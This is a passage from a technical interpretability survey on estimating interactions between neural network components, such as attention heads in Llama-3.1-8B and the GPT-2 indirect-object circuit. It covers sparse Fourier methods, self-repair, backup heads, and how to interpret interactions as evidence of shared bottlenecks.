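| Group | Fourier coefficient | Banzhaf score |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1/8 | 1/4 |
| B | −1/8 | 1/4 |
| C | −3/8 | 3/4 |
| A, B | −1/8 | −1/2 |
| A, C | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| B, C | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| A, B, C | 1/8 | −1 |

These agree with the Banzhaf scores calculated directly from the mixed differences. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the conversion as −2F(T) for groups of every size. That is correct for single components but gives the wrong sign for every pair. For A and B it would give +1/4 instead of −1/2, making substitutes look like complements. The paper cites the derivation by Kang and colleagues, which has the correct factor, so the formula in the *ProxySPEX* table seems to be a misprint.

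Fourier coefficients are averages, so measurement noise in them does not grow with group size, unlike in Harsanyi dividends. Converting them to an interaction index reintroduces some of this growth. An error of 0.01 in a coefficient becomes 0.04 for a pair's Banzhaf interaction and 0.08 for a triple's.

### SPEX

Kang and colleagues developed SPEX for the inputs of language models, such as words, but the mathematics is the same for components. It relies on two assumptions: few Fourier coefficients are large, and those belong to small groups, usually of fewer than five members. The method has three main steps:

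1. Choose coalitions according to a random code. A Fourier transform of, say, 256 such measurements gives 256 sums, each combining many of the true coefficients. If large coefficients are rare, many of these sums contain just one.
2. Repeat the measurements with certain components switched from on to off, or off to on, in every coalition. This reverses the sign of F(T) if T contains an odd number of the switched components. The pattern of reversals over many repetitions identifies the members of T. An error-correcting code determines which components to switch, so the method can still identify T when noise corrupts some of the signs.
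3. Subtract each identified coefficient from the other sums that contain it. This may leave only one large coefficient in some of them, so the search continues until it finds no more.

With the settings used in the main experiments, the search takes 31,488 runs for any number of components from 93 to 215. That is about three times as many runs as the pairwise matrix needs for 144 heads, but the search also covers groups of up to about five heads, of which there are roughly 500 million.

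Kang and colleagues tested how well the recovered coefficients predicted a sentiment classifier's output on new random masks (choices of which words to keep). For reviews of 16 to 31 words, SPEX explained 97% of the variance, compared with 75% for a model with no interactions. For reviews of 1,024 to 2,047 words, the figures were 71% and 59%. They warn that the method can fail if the interactions are not sparse.

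### ProxySPEX

Butler and colleagues cut the number of runs about tenfold by making a further assumption, called hierarchy: if a large group has an important interaction, smaller groups inside it usually do too. They examined the groups with the largest coefficients in a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. When they removed one member from one of these groups, the smaller group was also among those with the largest coefficients more than 80% of the time.

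ProxySPEX works as follows:

1. Draw random masks in which each component works with probability 1/2, and run the model on each.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the results. These are many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the previous ones. A tree splits on one component, then on another within each branch, which suits hierarchical interactions.
3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the fitted trees exactly. If a tree splits on component i and a coefficient is L in the branch without i and R in the branch with it, the coefficient for the same group is (L + R)/2, and the coefficient for that group plus i is (L − R)/2.
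4. Keep the largest coefficients. About 200 were enough in their tests.
5. Refit those coefficients to the original measurements if cross-validation shows an improvement, then convert them to an interaction index.

The third step computes interaction scores exactly for the trees, but the trees only approximate the network, so a score can reflect an error in the fit rather than an interaction in the network.

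### Attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B

Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with 32 layers of 32 heads. They studied three groups of 96 heads, from layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32. The outcome was the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about US history from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They used 120 questions to measure coalitions and kept 111 for testing.

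For each layer group, they ran the model with 5,000 random masks, setting the output of each ablated head to zero. This took about two and a half hours on one GPU. They then fitted ProxySPEX and LASSO, a linear regression that has no interaction terms and sets weak coefficients to zero, and used each fitted model to choose which heads to keep at several levels of pruning. As a third method, they tried 5,000 random sets of the required size and kept the one with the best accuracy on the 120 questions.

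The sets of heads chosen with ProxySPEX had the highest test accuracy in all three layer groups and at every level of pruning. Some interactions were therefore strong enough to improve the choice of heads. Test accuracy is better evidence of this than a good fit alone, because it comes from running the pruned models on new questions. But with 111 questions, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so small gaps between methods could be due to chance.

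The fitted coefficients also suggested that interactions become more important with depth. Butler and colleagues summed the squared Fourier coefficients for single heads, for groups within one layer and for groups spanning several layers. The share from interactions, particularly those within a layer, rose markedly in the later layers. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes heads in the early layers as contributing largely independently.

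Rescaling in the ablation complicates this result. After setting heads to zero, the experimenters multiplied the layer's remaining output by 32 divided by the number of heads still working. This creates interactions within a layer even when the heads' outputs simply add. For example, if a layer has two heads that contribute 1 and 0, both together give 1, the first alone gives 1 × 2 = 2, and the second alone gives 0. The mixed difference is 1 − 2 − 0 + 0 = −1, although the second head does nothing. The rescaling was the same at every depth, so it doesn't by itself explain the increase, but its effect on accuracy could differ between early and late layers. Repeating the experiment without rescaling, and with the logit difference as the outcome, would test whether the pattern comes from the heads themselves.

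A simpler experiment, measuring the complete pairwise matrix for 96 heads, would take 4,657 runs, slightly fewer than the 5,000 masks sampled. It would measure each pair directly in the otherwise intact model, but it would not measure interactions in larger groups.

### How estimates go wrong

If random masks keep each of 96 heads with probability 1/2, almost all of 5,000 masks leave between 30 and 66 heads working, and none is close to the intact set. Suppose the task needs just one of ten heads that are perfect backups for each other. All ten are off in only one mask in 1,024, so about five of the 5,000 masks would show that these heads matter. If the task instead needs all ten, the network would succeed under only about five masks. To learn about a mostly intact network, experimenters should include masks that leave most heads working.

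Converting the fitted coefficients to Shapley interactions makes this problem worse. The Shapley interaction index gives equal total weight to every context size, including sizes that random masks almost never produce, so a large part of the score depends on extrapolation.

**Interactions that are not sparse or hierarchical.** Boosted trees performed poorly on a test function that Butler and colleagues built from ten random groups of five inputs, with no effects from smaller groups. A tree is unlikely to split on any of the five inputs when none of them changes the average outcome by itself. Sparsity also depends on how we represent the function. A task that needs all ten heads in a group has one nonzero Harsanyi dividend but 1,024 nonzero Fourier coefficients of equal size.

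**Taking the largest of many noisy values inflates scores.** *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* defines a pair's synergy as its largest positive mixed difference in any context, and its redundancy as the size of its most negative one, with signs based on loss. With ten heads, each pair has 256 contexts. If a pair never interacts but its measured differences have independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, both scores will typically be about 0.28, and measuring more contexts will make them larger.

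The paper makes a similar mistake about single components. It states that if a component's smallest gain over the sampled contexts is negative, the true minimum is reliably negative too. That is true for exact measurements, but noise can push the smallest of many values below zero. The paper suggests comparing the minimum with its variation across random seeds, which doesn't solve the problem because the same bias occurs with every seed. A better method is to find the context with the smallest gain using one set of prompts, then measure the gain in that context again using another set.

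Searching many pairs has the same effect. Among 10,296 pairs that do not interact, the largest estimate would typically be almost four standard errors above zero. The remedy, as with a pairwise matrix, is to measure the selected pairs again, but with new contexts as well as new prompts.

### Checking the estimates

A fitted model should predict the values of coalitions it was not fitted on. The most useful test compares a model with interactions to one without, on the same new masks. In the three-head network, the best additive model explains 11/15, or 73%, of the variance over random coalitions, even though A is useless without C. Adding pairwise interactions raises this to 93%. An additive model can therefore score well when interactions are strong, so the improvement from adding pairs is more informative than its score.

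The new masks should resemble the ablations being studied. If the question is about removing a few heads from a working network, the experimenter can compare the predicted damage from single and double ablations with direct measurements. A fitted model that predicts well when half the network is ablated may predict poorly when only one or two heads are removed.

Repeating the estimate with new random coalitions, and separately with new prompts, shows how much it depends on each. Keeping the two checks separate helps because sampling more coalitions cannot correct for having too few prompts.

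Experimenters can also add an imaginary component that has no effect when switched on or off. Its true interaction with every other component is zero, so any nonzero estimate shows the size of the error. This check works for regression, boosted trees and estimators like SHAP-IQ. It does not test direct measurements of mixed differences, because they give exactly zero for such a component as long as all four runs use the same prompts and replacements.

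Checking that the estimated Shapley values add up to the correct total is much less useful. In permutation sampling, the contributions within each order sum to v(N) − v(none), so the estimates pass this test even after a single order has been sampled.

The most demanding check compares the estimator's scores with exact ones on about ten components. The experimenter calculates the exact scores by measuring every coalition (1,024 for ten components), then runs the estimator on the same components with far fewer coalitions. Including some suspected backups and some heads that work in sequence tests whether the estimator recovers both negative and positive interactions.

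## Testing the scores on a circuit whose parts are known

Comparing an estimator with exact scores checks the arithmetic, but not whether the scores describe how the network works. Testing that requires a circuit that researchers have traced by other means. The best-studied example is the GPT-2 small circuit for the task with Mary and John. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced it to 26 attention heads. They call the task indirect object identification because the missing name is the indirect object of "gave".

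### The task and the heads

In 99.3% of 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one, and the logit difference averaged 3.56 over all prompts. To solve the task, it is enough to find the names, discard the repeated one and output the other. Head 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, with both numbers counted from zero. The heads divide the work as follows.

| Role | Heads | What they do |
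|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce a similar signal by another route, using the previous-token heads' output |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Bring the signal to the last position and steer the name-movers away from "John" |
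| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to a name and lower its score |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute more when the name-movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues found most of these heads by path patching. They replaced one head's output with its output on a prompt containing three unrelated names, but only along the direct route to a chosen destination, and kept the other heads' outputs fixed. A large drop in the logit difference meant that the destination depended on that head. They started from the model's output, found the name-movers, then worked backwards to the heads that influence them.

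One of their experiments also measures an interaction. The S-inhibition heads carry two signals, the position of the first "John" and the name itself. With both signals intact, the logit difference was 3.55. It was −0.99 when the position signal pointed to the wrong name, 1.77 when the name signal did, and −3.16 when both did. The mixed difference is 3.55 + 0.99 − 1.77 − 3.16 = −0.39, which is small compared with the effect of position (at least 4.5). The effects of the two signals are therefore nearly additive, although the same four heads carry both.

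We can predict the signs of several interactions between heads from the circuit. Induction and duplicate-token heads should be substitutes because they offer two routes to the same information. The name-movers and their backups should also be substitutes. Heads that work in sequence, such as induction and S-inhibition heads, should be complements.

The labels are less certain for the backup name-movers than for the other heads. Wang and colleagues ablated all three name-movers, expecting the circuit to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated the path patching and kept the eight heads outside the other groups whose direct effect exceeded 2%, a threshold they call arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like name-movers. Of the other four, two attend equally to both names, one attends more to the repeated name, and one attends to the second "John" and lowers that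 name's logit.

The circuit is also incomplete. Wang and colleagues ablated the same heads from the full model and from the circuit running alone, searching for the sets that made the results differ most. The largest gap they found was 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. A score that marks a head outside the list of 26 as important is therefore not necessarily wrong.

### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues guessed that backups arise from dropout, which trains a network to cope with missing parts. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

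They compared two measures of a layer's importance on prompts about facts. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the predicted token's logit without passing through any later layer. The total effect is how much ablating the layer changes that logit. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. This is surprising because ablation can also disrupt later layers, so we might expect the total effect to be at least as large. In their detailed examples, ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more, and some late MLP layers that had been lowering the logit lowered it less.

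Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this to single heads and ordinary training text. They define

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Researchers found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several models. It was usually partial, and it varied so much from token to token that ablation sometimes improved the prediction. One source was a small set of neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output, though the set differed from prompt to prompt. Another was the final normalization step, which rescales the whole residual stream and may account for about 30% of the repair.

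Self-repair, like any compensation between heads, makes joint damage super-additive. If ablating one head raises a later head's contribution and nothing else changes, the damage from ablating both exceeds the sum of the separate damages by exactly that rise. Repair from normalization doesn't happen in any head, so it can show up as an interaction between heads that never respond to each other.

### Ablating the name-movers with their backups

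Gong and colleagues measured the damage from setting the name-movers and backups to zero. They used a single sentence template, on which the intact model's logit difference is 2.57.

| Ablated heads | Sum of single damages | Joint damage | Excess damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name-movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | −0.02 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | −0.07 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 | +0.63 |

Within each group, the damages are nearly additive. The excess between the two groups is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72, so the non-additivity comes from the interaction between name-movers and backups, as expected from the known circuit. Anyone who tested only pairs of name-movers could easily miss it.

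Gong and colleagues measured only about half of the compensation for ablating the name-movers in the eight backups, although they attribute the small damage to those heads. The name-movers' direct contribution was 2.52, but the logit difference fell by only 0.28, so other components made up about 2.24. The backups' direct contribution rose by 1.11, from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the other 133 heads rose by 1.17, from −0.77 to +0.39. The negative name-movers probably account for some of the rise among the other heads, since Wang and colleagues saw them become less negative after the same ablation, and one of them, 10.7, became positive. Compensation by heads other than the backups would also explain why the model keeps about half of its logit difference when all eleven name-movers and backups are ablated.

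The backups respond gradually to suppression of the name-movers. When Gong and colleagues suppressed the name-movers by 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, ablating one backup then caused average damage of 0.047, 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. Partial suppression would therefore have revealed this interaction too, only more weakly.

### Conditional co-ablation

To find backups without knowing them in advance, Gong and colleagues start from a set of heads that the researcher already considers important, here the three name-movers. They score every other head u in three steps:

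1. Ablate u from the intact network and record the change in every logit.
2. Ablate the name-movers, then ablate u as well, and record the further change.
3. Measure the size of each change with the Fisher matrix, and subtract the first size from the second.

A dormant backup has a small effect in the first step and a larger one in the second. A head that has the same effect in both steps scores zero.

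The proof that this captures interactions of every order uses the dividends of the damage function. Let P be the set of name-movers, and let D(M) now stand for the list of logit changes caused by ablating M. D(P+u) is the sum of the dividends of all groups inside P+u, and D(P) is the sum for all groups inside P. Subtracting D(P) from D(P+u) therefore leaves u's own effect plus the dividends of all groups that combine u with one or more name-movers. With three name-movers, there are seven such groups (three pairs, three triples and one group of four). Two runs per candidate are enough to measure the sum of these seven dividends, but not each dividend separately.

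The theorem concerns the change in u's effect, whereas the score compares squared effects. If a head's effect on one logit goes from 2 to −2, the interaction is large but the score is proportional to 4 − 4 = 0. On the same scale, a head whose effect grows from 2 to 3 scores 9 − 4 = 5, while a dormant head whose effect grows from 0 to 2 scores only 4, even though its effect changes more. The score is therefore useful for finding backup heads, but it doesn't measure how strongly two heads interact.

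Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads that are not name-movers and calculated the AUC, which here is the probability that a random backup head ranks above a random non-backup head.

| Basis of the ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating each head alone | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score of the intact network | 0.665 |
| Effect after ablating the name-movers | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation, pair interactions only | 0.927 |
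| Correlation with the name-movers' activity, without ablation | 0.93 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |
| Change in direct effect on the two names | 0.971 |
| Ratio of the two effects instead of their difference | 0.984 |

The gap between 0.941 and 0.665 shows that scores from the intact network can miss backups, but pair interactions alone reach 0.927, so higher-order interactions add little here. A simple correlation does almost as well without any ablation. The 0.971 for direct effects is the least surprising result, since Wang and colleagues chose the backups using a very similar measurement.

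Conditional co-ablation shares some of that advantage because it also ablates the name-movers. As a check, Gong and colleagues made a second list of backups using only the intact network, choosing heads that attend to the right name and tend to copy it but contribute little directly. Five heads qualified, three of them on the original list. Conditional co-ablation found the five with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on how the original researchers chose their labels.

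Only 8 of the 141 heads are backups, so the top of the ranking contains many errors despite the high AUC. The top eight heads included four backups, and the top twenty included about six. Ablating the top eight with the name-movers gave a logit difference that was on average 0.99 away from the result of ablating the real backups, compared with 1.24 for eight random heads.

The results depend on the starting set, as they should if the method detects a specific relation. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name-movers in the damage they caused, the size of the change in the output and their depth in the network. Starting from these matched sets gave an average AUC of about 0.40, slightly worse than chance. Starting from the S-inhibition heads gave 0.688. Adding one irrelevant head to the name-movers lowered the AUC to 0.92, and adding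 four lowered it to 0.74. Starting from a single name-mover still gave 0.94.

Normalization could have produced the result by rescaling every remaining head's contribution. To test this, Gong and colleagues fixed the scaling factors in all normalization steps at their values in the intact model. The AUC rose to 0.983. The backups kept 81% of their average score, while the average for the other heads fell from about zero to −0.030. Normalization was therefore mostly adding to the scores of irrelevant heads.

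The method is less successful at ranking heads by how much they repair. Gong and colleagues measured repair by ablating a starting set, holding one other head at its intact output so that it couldn't respond, and recording the further loss. In twelve tests with four kinds of starting set, the rank correlation between this loss and the score was positive eleven times, but it averaged only 0.12 overall and was 0.20 for the name-movers.

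### Unique, redundant and synergistic scores

Stochastic Hi-Fi, the method from *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, needs no starting set. It scores heads the same way it scores inputs, and a head's gain is how much it raises the logit difference. The unique score is the head's smallest gain. The redundant score is its gain when alone (with every other studied head ablated) minus its smallest gain, and the synergistic score is its largest gain minus its gain when alone. The three scores therefore add up to the largest gain.

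In the three-head network, where C supplies information that either A or B can deliver, each head's gain is 0 alone and ranges from 0 to 1 across all contexts. Each head therefore has unique and redundant scores of 0 and a synergistic score of 1. The scores don't show that A and B can replace each other, because this method counts a head as redundant only if it achieves something alone.

The paper's scores for pairs avoid this problem by recording the most positive and most negative mixed differences in any context. A and B get a redundancy of 1, and A and C get a synergy of 1.

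For GPT-2, the paper tested all 1,024 coalitions of ten heads: the three name-movers, the four S-inhibition heads, and one head each from the induction, duplicate-token and previous-token groups. The other 134 heads, including all eight backups, stayed active in every coalition.

| Pair of roles | Pairs | Average synergy | Average redundancy | Relation in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 | in sequence |
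| Previous-token and induction | 1 | 0.282 | 0.000 | in sequence |
| Duplicate-token and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.266 | 0.000 | in sequence |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 | alternative routes |
| S-inhibition and name-mover | 12 | 0.203 | 0.166 | in sequence |
| Two name-movers | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 | same role |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 | same role |

The first four rows match the circuit very well. The zeros also show that noise can't have contributed much to the extreme values, since the mixed difference for the pair of duplicate-token and induction heads was not clearly positive in any of 256 contexts.

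The paper reports that redundancy dominated among name-movers and among S-inhibition heads, as it had predicted, but in its own results average synergy is higher than average redundancy in both groups. Elsewhere it calls the S-inhibition heads mildly synergistic, which contradicts the reported finding. It also gives synergy minus redundancy as 0.193 for heads 5.5 and 7.3, the pair with the strongest synergy. That pair is one of four pairs of induction and S-inhibition heads whose average is 0.380, and the strongest pair can't be below the average of its own group.

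### What the single-head effect measures

The paper compares its results with a "first-order" effect for each head, which it equates with activation patching. This effect, v(i) − v(none), is the gain from restoring one head while the other nine are ablated. Most readers would expect it to be the damage from ablating that head in the intact network, v(N) − v(N without i), which can be very different.

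Wang and colleagues found name-movers 9.9 and 10.0 by patching one head at a time in an otherwise intact network, where the two heads' direct effects were among the largest of all. The paper's ten-head study measures their effects as −0.052 and −0.235, and the paper concludes that first-order patching almost misses them and that only interactions reveal their importance. The heads look useless in that study because the S-inhibition heads are ablated when each is tested, and without those heads a name-mover lacks the information about which name to avoid.

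Head 9.6 has the most unusual scores: −1.214 for unique, 1.368 for redundant and 0.038 for synergistic. The paper takes the negative unique score as a sign that 9.6 is a backup or opposes the name-movers, and cites the original study of the circuit, but that study lists 9.6 as one of the three main name-movers. The redundant score is also misleading. Alone, head 9.6 adds only 0.153 to the logit difference, and a perfect substitute could reduce that gain to zero but no further. Most of the 1.368 must therefore come from a context in which the head lowers the logit difference, perhaps by copying the wrong name.

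### The same heads in a larger set

The paper repeated the analysis with 26 heads, including the original ten. The gain from restoring a head alone changed considerably, because 16 more heads were now ablated in the starting network.

| Head | Role | Gain alone, ten heads studied | Gain alone, 26 heads studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6 | Name-mover | +0.153 | −0.299 |
| 9.9 | Name-mover | −0.052 | −0.525 |
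| 10.0 | Name-mover | −0.235 | −0.616 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | +0.467 | +0.017 |
| 8.10 | S-inhibition | +0.422 | +0.688 |
| 10.7 | Negative name-mover | not included | +1.052 |
| 11.10 | Negative name-mover | not included | +1.169 |

With 26 heads, the name-movers all lower the logit difference and the negative name-movers raise it, the reverse of their effects in the intact network. The circuit suggests that both kinds of head treat the name they attend to as before, but now attend more to "John", as the name-movers did when Wang and colleagues disrupted the S-inhibition heads' influence. A name-mover that copies "John" lowers the logit difference, and a negative name-mover that attends to "John" raises it.

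This reversal also explains the highest redundant scores, 3.068 for head 10.7 and 2.701 for head 11.10. Each head helps when restored alone and hurts badly in some other context. The score is the difference between these two effects, so a high score does not mean that another head can do the same job. The paper similarly describes negative name-movers and S-inhibition heads as redundant, with synergy minus redundancy averaging −0.877. They are substitutes arithmetically, but the negative value probably arises because the S-inhibition heads shift the negative name-movers' attention from "John" to "Mary".

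The actual backups have low redundant scores. Five of the eight are among the 26 heads, though the paper labels one of them, 10.10, as a name-mover. These five score between 0.021 and 0.188, and four of them rank 18th or lower. As in the three-head network, a backup can't score as redundant if it achieves nothing alone. The 26-head set also differs from the original circuit in that it includes 5.6, 11.3 and 11.6 but leaves out backups 9.7, 10.2 and 11.9.

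Scores for pairs changed too. Among name-movers, average synergy fell from 0.272 to 0.203 and average redundancy rose from 0.165 to 0.236, so redundancy became the larger of the two. Adding head 10.10 to the group may explain part of this change. But the S-inhibition group contains the same four heads in both studies, and its average synergy still fell from 0.200 to 0.148 while its average redundancy rose from 0.039 to 0.158.

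If both studies used the same prompts, synergy should not have fallen from 0.200 to 0.148. Every context in the ten-head study is also in the 26-head study, with the 16 added heads all working. Synergy is a maximum over contexts, so a complete search of the larger set could not lower it. Head 9.6's unique score is a minimum, so it should not have risen from −1.214 to −1.061 either. Testing all of the roughly 67 million coalitions of 26 heads would take more than two years at the speed of the ten-head study, so the larger analysis almost certainly sampled contexts and missed some of the extreme ones. Different prompts could also have contributed.

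### Which known facts the methods recover

Ablating the name-movers and backups as groups shows that one group compensates for the other, but only because the researchers already knew the groups. Conditional co-ablation requires knowing only the name-movers. It narrows 141 candidate heads to a short list that contains most of the backups, along with many other heads. It was not designed to find the name-movers or the order of the earlier stages.

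The exact pair scores for ten heads recover much of that earlier structure without using the heads' roles. They show that the induction and duplicate-token heads are alternatives and that both depend on the S-inhibition heads to be useful. They do not show which head comes first, because a mixed difference is symmetric, but the layer numbers give the order. The scores are less clear about the name-movers, whose backups worked in every coalition. The single-head scores are the least reliable guide to the circuit, since they do not distinguish a reversal of sign from redundancy and do not reveal the backups.

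Both kinds of interaction could be tested exactly on a different set of ten heads, such as the three name-movers, the four backups that most resemble them and three S-inhibition heads. The 1,024 coalitions would then include the name-movers with and without their backups, and both groups with and without the S-inhibition heads that steer them.

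## What a large interaction shows about a shared bottleneck

A large interaction between two heads is only weak evidence that they share a bottleneck, a later variable or component through which both of their effects must pass. Heads can interact strongly without sharing a bottleneck, and their effects can be perfectly additive even when they do share one. The pattern of interactions across many pairs is stronger evidence, and experiments on the suspected bottleneck are stronger still.

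### One bottleneck, any interaction

Suppose heads A and B each send a signal of 1 to a single later unit, and the outcome is that unit's output. The interaction between A and B depends on how the unit transforms its input.

| Unit's output | Neither head works | Only A | Only B | Both | Mixed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the sum | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| The sum, capped at 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
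| Only what exceeds 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

In all three cases the unit is a complete bottleneck, since A and B can affect the outcome only through it. Yet the heads contribute separately in the first case, either can substitute for the other in the second, and neither contributes without the other in the third.

A single unit can produce all three results, just as the accuracy threshold did for different starting values. For example, a unit might pass on only the part of its total input that exceeds 1, up to a maximum output of 1. If A and B each send it 1, their mixed difference is +1, −1 or 0 when a third head always sends 0, 1 or 2. The interaction measures how the unit's response curves over the range of inputs that the ablations cover.

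### Interactions without a task-specific bottleneck

Every component of a transformer affects the output through the same final normalization step. In this sense they all share a bottleneck, but that doesn't explain how the network does any particular task.

Normalization divides the residual stream by its length, up to a constant factor. Suppose the outcome depends on one direction in the stream. Head A writes 2 in that direction, head B writes 2 in a perpendicular direction that the outcome ignores, and the rest of the stream adds 1 in a third perpendicular direction. With both heads working, the length is 3 and the outcome is 2/3, or 0.67. Without B, the length falls to √5 and the outcome rises to 0.89. Without A, the outcome is 0 whether or not B works. The mixed difference is 0.67 − 0.89 − 0 + 0 = −0.23 (rounding at the end), so the heads are substitutes, although B's only effect on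 the outcome is to shrink A's contribution. If the outcome is a probability, the softmax is another source of interaction, as it was for the two heads that each added 2 to the logit difference.

Two components can also interact because one reads the other's output. Let x be the residual stream entering a layer, h the output of one of its heads, and m the layer's MLP together with the normalization before it. After the layer, the stream is

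- x + h + m(x + h) with both working,
- x + m(x) without the head,
- x + h without the MLP,
- x without either.

The mixed difference is m(x + h) − m(x), which is how much the head changes the MLP's output. It can be nonzero even if m is linear, because the head's output is part of the MLP's input. For example, if x is 0, h is 1 and the MLP doubles its input, the value is 3 with both components, 1 with only the head, 0 with only the MLP and 0 with neither, so the mixed difference is 3 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 2.

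In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, Khemais (2026) derives this quantity with the opposite sign, as the error of an additive model in which deleting a head leaves every other output unchanged. For a small head output, the error is approximately the derivative of m times h, and if the curvature of m is bounded, the remainder grows no faster than the square of h. In small transformers trained on a synthetic task, larger measured interactions went with worse predictions from the additive model (a rank correlation of −0.83 over 39 ablations). These ablations showed no threshold below which an interaction was safe to ignore. The first 14 had seemed to separate into a group that the additive model described and one that it did not, but the next 25 filled the gap.

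Finally, an outcome may have a floor. Suppose a model answers 85% of four-option questions correctly, and ablating either of two components lowers its accuracy by 40 percentage points, to 45%. Without a floor, the two effects would add, and ablating both would lower accuracy by 80 points, to 5%. But guessing gives 25% accuracy, so the actual drop is only 60 points, and the components look like complements.

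### The pattern that one common curve leaves

One interaction cannot distinguish these causes from each other, but a whole matrix of pairs can sometimes show that a single curve produced all of them. Suppose v = g(s), where s is a sum to which component i contributes eᵢ regardless of what else is working. If the contributions are small, then

D(i) ≈ g′(s)·eᵢ

and, by the formula for a curved outcome scale, the mixed difference of i and j with everything else working is approximately

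g″(s)·eᵢ·eⱼ.

We can't observe the contributions eᵢ directly, but we can replace them with the single damages:

mixed difference of i and j ≈ k·D(i)·D(j), with k = g″(s)/g′(s)².

The constant k is the same for every pair. For four heads P, Q, R and S with single damages of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and k = −0.1, the matrix is as follows.

| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
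| Q | −0.2 | | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| R | −0.3 | −0.6 | | −1.2 |
| S | −0.4 | −0.8 | −1.2 | |

Wherever two rows both have entries, one is a multiple of the other, as in a rank-one matrix. The diagonal is empty because the same head can't be ablated twice, so the test has to use the other entries. Any four components can be split into two pairs in three ways, and multiplying the two pairs' interactions should give the same product each time. Here PQ × RS, PR × QS and PS × QR all equal 0.24. This check doesn't require knowing the damage from ablating each component alone. If that damage is known to be positive for every component, a quicker check is whether all the pair interactions have the same sign, as they should.

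Noise can produce part of the same pattern. An error in D(i) shifts every entry in row i and column i by the same amount, and this shift alone forms a matrix of rank two or less. It therefore helps to run the single ablations on more prompts than the pairs.

The rule is exact for ablations of any size if each ablation multiplies the outcome by a fixed fraction. Then k = 1/v(N), and taking logarithms removes the interaction. For most other curves, the rule fails when the effects are large. In the extreme case of the capped unit, ablating either head alone does no damage, so the rule predicts no interaction, but the mixed difference is −1. A matrix that is not close to rank one is therefore much weaker evidence against a sharp common curve than against a gentle one.

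A good fit also does not show where the curve is, because the final normalization, the softmax or a unit specific to the task could each produce the same pattern.

Few studies have looked for evidence of a shared bottleneck. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) measured interactions among important feed-forward neurons in two language models, using 184 pairs in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 in Qwen3-4B. The summed interactions for each prompt correlated with the deficit from single neurons at only 0.20 and 0.18. The paper interprets this as evidence that the interactions are noise around an additive whole. With 16 prompts, however, a correlation must reach about 0.5 to be distinguishable from chance, and summing over pairs can hide a consistent pattern among them.

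### Interactions that a change of scale removes

Psychologists have faced the same problem in memory research. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagines an experiment in which people recall items after 5 or 20 seconds under two conditions. The probability of a correct answer falls further in one condition. This does not establish that forgetting is faster there, because forgetting is a loss in the quality of the stored information, and the curve relating that quality to the probability of a correct answer is unknown. Loftus draws four possible curves for the same data. Two preserve the interaction, one removes it and one reverses it.

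Loftus argues that if we know only that the curve always rises, the interpretable interactions are crossovers, in which the effect of one factor changes direction or disappears depending on the level of the other. We can check for a crossover by comparing half the mixed difference with each head's average effect over the two states of the other head. If half the mixed difference is the smallest of the three in size, both heads keep the direction of their effects and the interaction is not a crossover. The subtitle of *Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) makes the general point that the smallest effect in a design of this kind is always uninterpretable.

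Knowing only part of the curve's shape can be enough to infer the sign of an interaction in logits from its sign in probability. When two answers compete, once the probability of one is above 0.5, it rises more and more slowly as the logit difference grows. Suppose that two heads each help in every context and all four measured probabilities are above 0.5. If the heads are complements in probability, they are also complements in logits, because equal steps in probability require larger steps in logits at higher probabilities. If they are substitutes in probability, they could be complements, substitutes or additive in logits.

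The choice of scale alone cannot explain a crossover, but a shared bottleneck can. The capped unit adds its inputs and then applies a cap. It produces a crossover because A has an effect when B is ablated and none when B works. Loftus's argument does not apply here because it requires a curve that always rises, and the unit's curve is flat once it reaches the cap.

Interpretability researchers can record the suspected variable directly, whereas Loftus had to infer the quality of a memory from people's answers.

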